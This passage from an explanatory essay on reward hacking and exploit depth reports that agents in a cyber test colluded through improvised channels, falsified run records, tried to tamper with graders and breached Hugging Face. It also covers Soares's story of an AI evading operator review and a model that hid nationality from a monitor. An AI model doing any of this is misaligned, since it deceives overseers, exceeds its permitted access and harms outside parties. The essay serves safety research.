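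This kind of cheating was rare. Anthropic's revised system card for Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports a stricter check for unintended solutions. The check flagged 11 questions, just under 1 percent of the total, in the run where several agents worked together. That count doesn't separate cases where the model identified the test from cases where it came across a leaked answer.

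Anthropic then blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Opus 4.6 still answered eight of them correctly, so in most cases it had not needed the unintended solution. The correction lowered its overall score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

Anthropic made the same correction for Sonnet 4.6, which scored about four percentage points lower on the test. The check also flagged 11 unintended solutions for Sonnet 4.6, and the model answered five of those questions correctly once the leaks were gone. The weaker searcher therefore reached unintended solutions just as often. This is weak evidence about deep exploits, because finding a leaked answer by accident may take only one search.

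### A cyber test with impossible tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

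About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account in addition to OpenAI's report. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis,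 and the researchers expect that some errors remain.

Many of the agents had no honest way to succeed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit with the specified vulnerability. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. By those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In hide-and-seek, the seekers learned a longer exploit after the hiders blocked the shorter one, whereas here a fault in the test had blocked the intended solution.

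The table shows the main stages.

| July 2026 | What the agents did | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Left messages for each other in an internal service for installing software | A shared message board |
| 8–9 | Worked out how the test generates its flags | The correct flag for any task |
| 9 | Took over an outside customer's computing environment | A convenient base on the internet |
| 10 | Found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online | The ability to upload data there |
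| 11, early morning | Got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its files | Credentials for internal systems |
| 11, afternoon | Ran their own commands on a server | A way to reach more servers |
| 12 | Gained administrator-level access to parts of the system | Private data and code |

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face blocked the rest the next day. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

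### The shorter exploit they already had

Long before the attack, the agents had an exploit that would have worked. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent suggested how the test generates its flags. Another later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents took four hours to find a universal cheat. From then on, an agent could calculate the right flag for its task and submit it, even if the task was impossible.

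But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI had set up no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe that a calculated flag would have earned a perfect score. The researchers did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so some agents may have cheated successfully by submitting a calculated flag.

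The agents therefore spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one. Others tried to alter the records of their runs or interfere with the grading. In about 7 percent of the runs that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All of the cases the researchers noticed were small trials.

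Cheating on this test took a few agents a few hours, but someone who saw only the attack might conclude that it takes hundreds of agents several days. A long search can make the easiest exploit look much deeper than it is, especially when the searcher is wrong about what the scorer checks.

For the same reason, the depth of the attack itself depends on what counts as a gain. No one has shown that it raised a score, so it was not a successful way to cheat on the test. It did produce a forbidden effect, which took at least three dependent stages: getting credentials, making a server reveal its files and running commands on it. Each stage gave the agents new access that they could test immediately, so they could tell whether it had worked before completing the chain.

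### Looking for answers or for the scorer

Before the August reports, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's report also describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

The researchers' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An AI analysis of the agents' reasoning found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' runs. It labeled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and as finding solutions or records for about 30. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The two motives overlap, since a record of another agent's run might contain a solution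 and show how it was scored.

The agents' reasoning is evidence against Fortune's suggestion that they may not have thought of this as cheating. They often wrote that what they were doing was unintended or outside their task, and at least one refused to join the attack for that reason. Even so, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined.

The agents' motive affects how close the attack brought them to any gain. An agent that steals a solution can submit it at once, while an agent that learns how the scorer works still has to find a way to fool it. Many of the agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, and if they were right, there was no legitimate solution to steal. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents worked on a step that could help them only if several later steps also succeeded.

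### What sharing partial results changed

Several agents each found part of the route into Hugging Face, so none had to find all of it. The agent that started the message board asked whether anyone had credentials. A day later, another agent found and posted some, and also discovered how to make a server reveal its files. A third agent repeated this and posted the method, and a fourth was the first to run commands on the server. OpenAI says an agent had already confirmed that the method for running commands would work, but had not used it.

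Agents that share results can complete a long exploit that they would almost never complete separately. Suppose an exploit has five steps, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of finding each step. An agent working alone has a one in ten billion chance of completing all five. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is still only about one in 14 million. But if every agent can start from the latest posted result, the chance that at least one of the 700 finds a given step is 99.9 percent, and the chance that the group completes all five is about 99.6 percent.

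The calculation assumes that agents' successes are independent, which is unlikely when nearly all of them run on the same model. It also assumes that they recognize useful results, which they seem to have been good at. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed that the server would reveal its files, and the share then rose quickly to over 90 percent. Unlike Go-Explore, which relies on a programmer's rule for what to keep, these agents could read a message and judge whether to build on it.

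Sharing also let the agents learn things about the scorer that none could have learned alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had finished. The earliest reports showed only that something had read the flag. A later one, which at least half a dozen other agents helped prepare, showed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

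These experiments could make an agent fail its own task and brought it no benefit. The organizers recruited agents that had little budget left, or argued that a volunteer had already spoiled its chances by seeing a calculated flag. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early to help the group.

Avida's populations could also tolerate a harmful mutation on the way to evolving the EQU function. Before they stopped, the agents that incurred the loss shared what they had learned on the message board.

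Mistakes also spread through the board. The agent that started the board told its successor that the scorer checked how an agent had obtained its flag. Other agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, which steered them away from the exploit that would have worked. Agents overwrote each other's work and based predictions on very little data. Wijk and colleagues could not easily tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

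### Habits that training had rewarded

OpenAI reports that some of the habits behind the agents' attack on 8 July had already earned rewards in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no control for setting one. The agent searched its surroundings, gained control of the machine and changed the time that way.

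Each of these was a complete exploit with its own reward, and each reward made similar behaviour more likely. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often and improvised ways to communicate. The overall rate of improvised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working together had been useful.

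Training had therefore supplied stepping stones, much as the simpler logic functions did in Avida. Reinforcement learning only had to reward searching for a way around obstacles, asking other agents for help and copying an answer when one was available. The agents could then combine these habits during a run to carry out the whole attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for these stepping stones is separate from the attack's success, so it is legitimate to apply the weak form's clause about something supplying the missing signal.

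This evidence still comes from OpenAI and concerns its own training. Reviewers searched past runs after the incident, knowing what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose. OpenAI hasn't reported a comparison with a similar model that never received these rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it had access to the same message board and may have learned some of the same habits.

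### What the reports can't separate

Pre-trained knowledge, reasoning, habits from training and shared results all seem to have helped the agents reach Hugging Face, but they all helped at once. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. More reasoning might make deep exploits easier to find, or an agent that runs for longer might have more time to come across a board that others have already built.

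The choice of runs also limits the evidence, because Wijk and colleagues mainly studied agents that had used the board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and studying the ones that never found the board could have shown how far an agent gets by itself. OpenAI could answer some of these questions by repeating the test in a secure copy of the environment and changing one condition at a time. It could block communication between agents, remove the impossible tasks or tell the agents exactly how the scorer works.

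After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Those additions don't remove the model's knowledge of computer security, so the frequency of deep exploits depends partly on whether a capable model looks for them. A low rate under one set of instructions is therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't find them.

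### Familiar methods in a new order

Some of what the agents did combined known methods, which may not have required much insight. The BrowseComp answers were public, as was the means of decoding them. The Hugging Face credentials were already exposed online, and OpenAI describes part of the attack as a creative combination of publicly available tools. But OpenAI also reports that the agents found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, so known methods don't explain the whole incident.

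An exploit can be deep even when every step in it is familiar. Planning usually means arranging known actions to reach a new goal, as a chess player does with the legal moves. An agent that knows every method still has to find the right sequence, just as an agent can know all 18 actions in the combination lock without knowing which sequence opens it.

An agent that can see after each stage whether its choice worked can get through without a plan, just as a player can when each right step earns a point. A long chain of familiar methods therefore doesn't prove that the agent planned. Much of the Hugging Face attack seems to have developed this way. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them, hoping to find something useful. The agent that first ran commands on the server wrote that it might find other agents' hidden logs, which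 "could have novel exploration".

The attempt to replace the target programs looks more like planning. The agents had to build a version that they could exploit in the required way, put it where they thought the test might load it from, and make the test reload its target. They chose these steps before they could carry them out. They completed the first two for many of the tasks but never managed the third, so the attempt gained them nothing. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the test might never have loaded a program from that location. If so, the agents had planned several steps ahead using a mistaken model of the system, and more search within that model would not have helped.

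## What longer horizons and better search change

Finding an exploit and carrying it out take different abilities. Speedrunners needed about a year to find a way to run their own code in the original Super Mario Bros., but a device can replay their button presses with no understanding of the game. An AI system that can work longer without a mistake is better at carrying out long exploits. Whether it also finds deeper ones depends on how it searches and what it already knows.

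### Carrying out a long chain

Suppose an exploit takes 32 steps, and an agent has the same independent chance of getting each one right. The table shows how often the agent completes all 32 steps if one mistake ends the attempt, and how often it does so if it can retry each step once.

| Reliability per step | Completes the chain, no retries | Completes the chain, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
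| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 97% | 38% | 97% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

Raising the agent's success rate per step from 90 to 99 percent makes it 21 times as likely to finish. Allowing the 90 percent agent one retry per step has the same effect, because it then fails a step only if both attempts fail.

A retry helps only if the agent notices the mistake and the mistake does no lasting damage. If the 90 percent agent could notice and retry only half of its mistakes, it would finish about 16 percent of the time. Speedrunners working in an emulator can undo any mistake, but someone breaking into a guarded network may not get a second try.

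Steps also tend to fail for shared reasons, which can make the simple calculation badly wrong in either direction. Suppose an agent misunderstands the task in one run out of ten and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average reliability is still 90 percent per step, yet it completes the chain 90 percent of the time instead of the predicted 3 percent. Another agent might perform 31 steps perfectly but lack a skill that the remaining step requires. Its average reliability is about 97 percent per step, but it never completes the chain.

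The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test of this length called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

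If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, 3 successes in 10 would imply a reliability of 96.3 percent per step, and 6 in 10 would imply 98.4 percent. So cutting the failure rate at each step by a little more than half would double the number of completed attacks. But with only ten attempts per version, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would still get six or more of those successes about 18 percent of the time.

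The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* cites AISI's estimate that human experts would need about 20 hours for the 32-step attack. It also notes that the latest models are too capable for AISI's test environment and have departed from earlier trends, making forecasting difficult. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a mistake probably did little more than slow the model down. The same model might do much worse where mistakes have consequences.

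The test probably measures length more than depth. As in the Hugging Face attack, each successful step gives the attacker new access it can test immediately. The model was also told to attack the network. The results are good evidence that models can now carry out long attacks, but weaker evidence that they can find a sequence whose early steps give no sign of progress.

Greater reliability somewhat reduces the number of attempts needed to find such a sequence. A searcher that finds the right 32 steps but performs each one correctly only 90 percent of the time will usually see the sequence fail and may discard it. It would need to try the right sequence 29 times on average before it worked, compared with 1.4 times at 99 percent. In a combination lock with 18 actions, that 21-fold reduction offsets about one extra unrewarded step.

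A better prior can save far more attempts because it improves the choice at every step. In the ten-step lock, raising the chance of a right guess from 50 to 90 percent per step cuts the average from about 1,024 attempts to about three. A language model that learns more about computer security may improve in both ways at once, so we can't tell from a longer chain alone which improvement made it possible.

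### Searching for the plan with the best rating

A system that searches better can compare more plans before it acts. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this becomes dangerous if the system aims to find the plan that an evaluator will rate highest. Any evaluator will overrate some plans, and a system that compares every possible plan is likely to pick one of those. Turner was about 95 percent confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent system, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the system.

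Turner describes this as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-rated option to be worse than its rating. The curse is fairly mild when the errors follow a bell curve. The best-rated of three equally good plans is then overrated by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the best-rated of a million by about 4.9. Turner's argument therefore depends on a few plans with enormous errors. In one of Turner's examples, a very intelligent child who cares only about his mother's ratings studies how she judges him and finds that writing strange marks on a blackboard, with his head at a particular angle, should earn a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

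Turner doesn't conclude that planning itself is dangerous. A person choosing between three research projects might reject the best one because they're in a bad mood, but they are unlikely to come to serious harm. People usually consider only a few plans, drawn from their knowledge and habits. A child who cares about working hard, rather than what his mother thinks of his work, has no reason to look for ways to fool her.

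One critic in the comments under Turner's posts argued that an AI that searched all plans would outcompete one that didn't, and that an AI that ruled out some plans would still choose the best-rated of the rest. The critic added that people don't search exhaustively, yet some reason their way into cults. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than expected, but argued that exhaustive search wastes effort because the system has to defend its own evaluator against the plans it is searching through.

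Turner wrote a short program to illustrate a safer agent. It repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps those it predicts will produce more diamonds, the example goal in the discussion. Another critic thought this was still just a search for high ratings. Turner replied that an agent rewarded in training for high ratings might propose studying the evaluator, while one rewarded for making diamonds would propose ways to make them. The critic answered that safety would then depend on the agent's training, which Turner's argument had not covered.

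Their disagreement was therefore partly about the agent's prior. Two agents that use the same procedure to compare plans can find different exploits, because their earlier training makes them consider different plans.

Turner then argued that gradient descent, which reduces a network's error step by step, is very different from choosing among all the networks with the lowest possible error. The critic thought such a choice was still a decent first approximation of gradient descent, but acknowledged that the approximation could fail if the best solution lay in a narrow valley surrounded by very bad ones and differed in kind from the solutions training could reach.

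Turner's counterexample was distillation, in which a large network teaches a small one. A small network can reach a lower error this way than by training directly on the same task, so direct training must have missed a better solution. The critic didn't dispute this, but didn't see how it changed the conclusion.

Better search changes the conclusion for deep exploits, which the critic's narrow valley describes well. In the ten-step lock, an exhaustive search always finds the prize, while a policy-gradient method almost never receives a useful update. Turner's objection therefore holds for deep exploits, where the critic's approximation fails. The approximation works for long exploits that are shallow, because every part of the exploit earns reward, so gradient descent has a slope to follow and may reach much the same result as an exhaustive search.

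Distillation itself is weaker evidence. It shows that training can miss better solutions, but not that those solutions are deep or that any of them are exploits.

A third commenter suggested that learning from experience is also an unlimited search for ways to fool the evaluator, but so slow that it might be safe. How well slowness protects depends on the exploit. An evolutionary algorithm found the Q\*bert bug within ten hours.

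### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

Training by small steps could also produce a system that plans, and that system could find exploits that training would never have reached. In the essay *Deep Deceptiveness*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses an invented story to describe how this might happen.

In the story, an AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory and sends the instructions to human operators. Its developers have trained it to abandon any line of thought that leads towards deceiving people. The AI notices that long sets of instructions cause long delays and estimates that its next set has a more than 1 percent chance of blocking the laboratory for 200 years. The delays happen because the operators are reviewing the instructions. The AI can't consider this, because thinking about how operators review its work is too close to thinking about how to deceive them.

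The AI then goes through several steps that are useful in ordinary work:

1. It looks for patterns in the delays and finds that they depend on the length and novelty of the instructions, and on which operators are working.
2. Its reasoning repeatedly stops when it gets close to the forbidden subject, so another part of the system investigates the interruption.
3. That part translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, a method that has worked for strategy games and for routing data.
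4. It searches the network for a solution and finds one: send about a dozen small requests first, then send the long one on a particular day of the week.

The solution gets the instructions past the operators without a careful review. The training against deception doesn't prevent this because it never covered abstract networks. If the developers extended the training to these networks, they might damage the AI's ability to play games or route data.

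Soares calls the story unlikely and says that real systems will reason in stranger ways. The story's underlying argument is that training can build each general method gradually, on tasks that involve no deception, and the system can then combine the methods for the first time in a single run. If so, training never has to get through a series of unrewarded steps, because it rewards each method separately and the trained system combines them by planning.

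An exploit's depth for the training process can differ greatly from its depth for the system that training produces. This is a serious problem for any attempt to infer safety from the weakness of gradient descent. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence of this, since training had already rewarded several of the habits behind the attack. But Soares's story is not evidence that a system would combine its methods in this way, or do so often.

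Soares describes two ways to keep an AI from deceiving its operators. Developers could ensure that deceiving the operators never helps the AI reach its goals, so that it could freely consider deception and decide against it. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its methods in a way that exploits the benefits of deception. Soares thinks the second approach is possible, but that it requires understanding the AI's reasoning far better than people who propose simply penalizing deception seem to expect.

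Mark Xu of the research group ARC raised objections to a draft. Xu thought that most people working on the problem would train an AI to report its reasoning faithfully, instead of just penalizing deception. Soares replied that some researchers at major labs did seem to think a penalty might be enough, and that training an AI to report its reasoning runs into a similar problem. Xu also asked why the AI would get around the restriction by translating its problem into a network rather than by a more ordinary route. Soares agreed the question was fair and left it open.

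Xu's question is also relevant to an exploit's depth. If an ordinary route works, the AI may need very little search to find it, and the elaborate story would overstate how hard the problem is for the AI.

### Planning with a faulty model

The AI in Soares's story plans successfully because its abstract network describes the operators well enough. A planner with a worse model may find a plan that works only in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses this mathematically, and calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality.

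The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable. If the agent can choose among all slight variations of some policy, and the model doesn't rank every policy exactly as reality does, the model must rank at least one pair in the wrong order. The only exception is a model or a reality in which every policy does equally well. The result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only those nearly free of randomness. The theorem applies to worlds with finitely many states and actions.

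The theorem doesn't mean that every planner will go badly wrong, because the difference between the two misranked policies may be tiny. A second result deals with larger mistakes. Suppose each move earns between 0 and 1 point. Let *δ* be the largest error in the model's predictions for any single move, measured as a difference in probability, and let *ε* be the number of points by which the model and reality may disagree before anyone minds. Then a serious misranking is impossible if the agent plans no further ahead than

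*H* = ½ · [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

This horizon is how far into the future rewards still carry much weight. It differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, which measures how hard a game is to search.

If *ε* is one point, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√*δ*. A model with an error of 1 percent is then safe for planning about 11 moves ahead, and a model with an error of 0.01 percent for about 101 moves. To plan about ten times as far with the same guarantee, the agent needs a model with a hundredth of the error. Beyond the safe horizon a serious misranking may exist, but even then the agent might never come across it.

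Model error therefore limits how much a planner gains from looking further ahead. If an agent uses a faulty model to plan a long exploit of a real system, the plan may exploit an error in the model instead, and it will then fail when the agent tries it. This may have happened with the replacement programs that OpenAI's agents prepared. An agent that can check the result of each step is much less exposed to this problem, because it can correct its model before planning the next step.

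If the developers train or score the agent inside the faulty model, though, the plan only has to work there, as with Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes. In that case, a more accurate simulator removes exploits, while a longer planning horizon gives the agent more ways to use those that remain.

Some agents also make little use of a world model when they have one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents a world model for simulating the results of their actions. Some agents ran a simulation less than 1 percent of the time, and agents misused the predictions in about 15 percent of cases. Performance sometimes fell by up to 5 percent when agents had the model available or were required to use it. The agents mainly struggled to decide when to simulate and what to do with the result. A better tool for looking ahead may therefore have little effect on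 which exploits an agent finds until the agent learns to use it.

### Exploits that appeared in larger networks

Researchers can test whether capability changes which exploits appear by keeping the task and reward fixed and varying the learner. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. They trained each agent on a faulty reward, then measured how well it did on the true goal. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

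| Environment | Faulty rewards tested | Performance on the true goal fell | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey took longer, because the stopped car never arrived.

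This exploit needed no long chain of actions, since the agent only had to brake and then do nothing. Braking may have lowered the average speed before the other cars benefited, but the agent would have gone unrewarded only for a moment. A more capable learner can therefore find a different exploit without finding a deeper one. Perhaps the larger networks were better at judging how their car affected the others.

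Agents with larger networks didn't always behave worse. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the ordinary game. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continues, which let them earn reward for staying alive without shooting or moving.

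Training time and precision of control mattered as well as size. With another Riverraid reward, longer training first improved performance on the true goal and then worsened it. In a traffic task, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same faulty reward but did worse on the true goal.

These were small networks in simulators, trained several years before the language-model agents that attacked real systems. Four of the nine faulty rewards caused no drop in true performance. The sudden changes are still a useful warning, because someone who had tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen a car merging normally and had little reason to expect a larger network to leave it on the ramp.

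### Removing the reward for preparation

If deep exploits depend on later rewards reinforcing earlier steps, developers could try to prevent them by cutting that connection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to all the reward that follows it. MONA favours an action *a* in situation *s* according to

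*r<sup>I</sup>*(*s*, *a*) + *r<sup>A</sup>*(*s*, *a*),

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later but doesn't wait to see what happens. An agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer thinks are sensible.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In two of them, the methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could affect an earlier step.

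In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned some reward for tests that were valid and correct, and more for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote better code. This held across ten training runs for each method.

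The model was already good at programming, so the researchers had to make the task harder by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this prompt affected what the model explored and learned, so ordinary training might not produce the same exploit as readily in a model that starts out trying to do well.

In the second environment, the same language model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

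With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It summarized the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

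The monitor had surprisingly little effect on this exploit. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, which shaped what it tried. The exploit thus depended on the model's prior as well as the reward.

The third environment is the most direct test of looking ahead. An agent on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, but a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn a second point if it first blocks the camera with one box, which brings no reward, and then pushes both boxes into the hole. The researchers calculated the agent's best actions from a complete description of the game, so the agent didn't have to find the exploit by chance.

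An agent that optimized one step at a time, with good approval for the intended behaviour, pushed in a single box. As the researchers let it optimize over more steps, it became more likely to block the camera. This is unusually clean evidence that looking further ahead can let an agent find an exploit, because they varied the horizon within the same game. But the agent had a perfect model of its environment, which real agents seldom have.

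Ordinary training doesn't always settle on a multi-step exploit, even after trying it. In an unfinished fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did try this, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. They earned more when they coordinated, but they always went back to competing. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and the presence of two learners made training unstable.

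MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each application and checking the result. The exploit returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision.

The method also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers. A single step can be quite large. In the programming task, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens at a time. Turner's argument about evaluators covers agents that seek an overseer's approval. Turner expects little trouble if such an agent has only a few possible actions, but expects it to find ways to fool the overseer if one action can be several paragraphs long. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves the agent with a reason to manipulate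 whoever gives the approval.

MONA also doesn't remove habits that a model already has. If earlier training inclined a model to prepare exploits, it may keep doing so under MONA, even though MONA gives it no extra reward for the preparation. This limits how well MONA would work against the kind of system Soares describes, which learned each of its methods on other tasks.

MONA's main drawback is that it also discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But top players at first took AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol for a mistake. An overseer with their judgement would have disapproved, and an agent trained on that approval would probably never have learned to play it. Errors in the approval can also make the agent worse at ordinary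 tasks. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in the camera game, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do well, which brought it closer to the point where it would block the camera.
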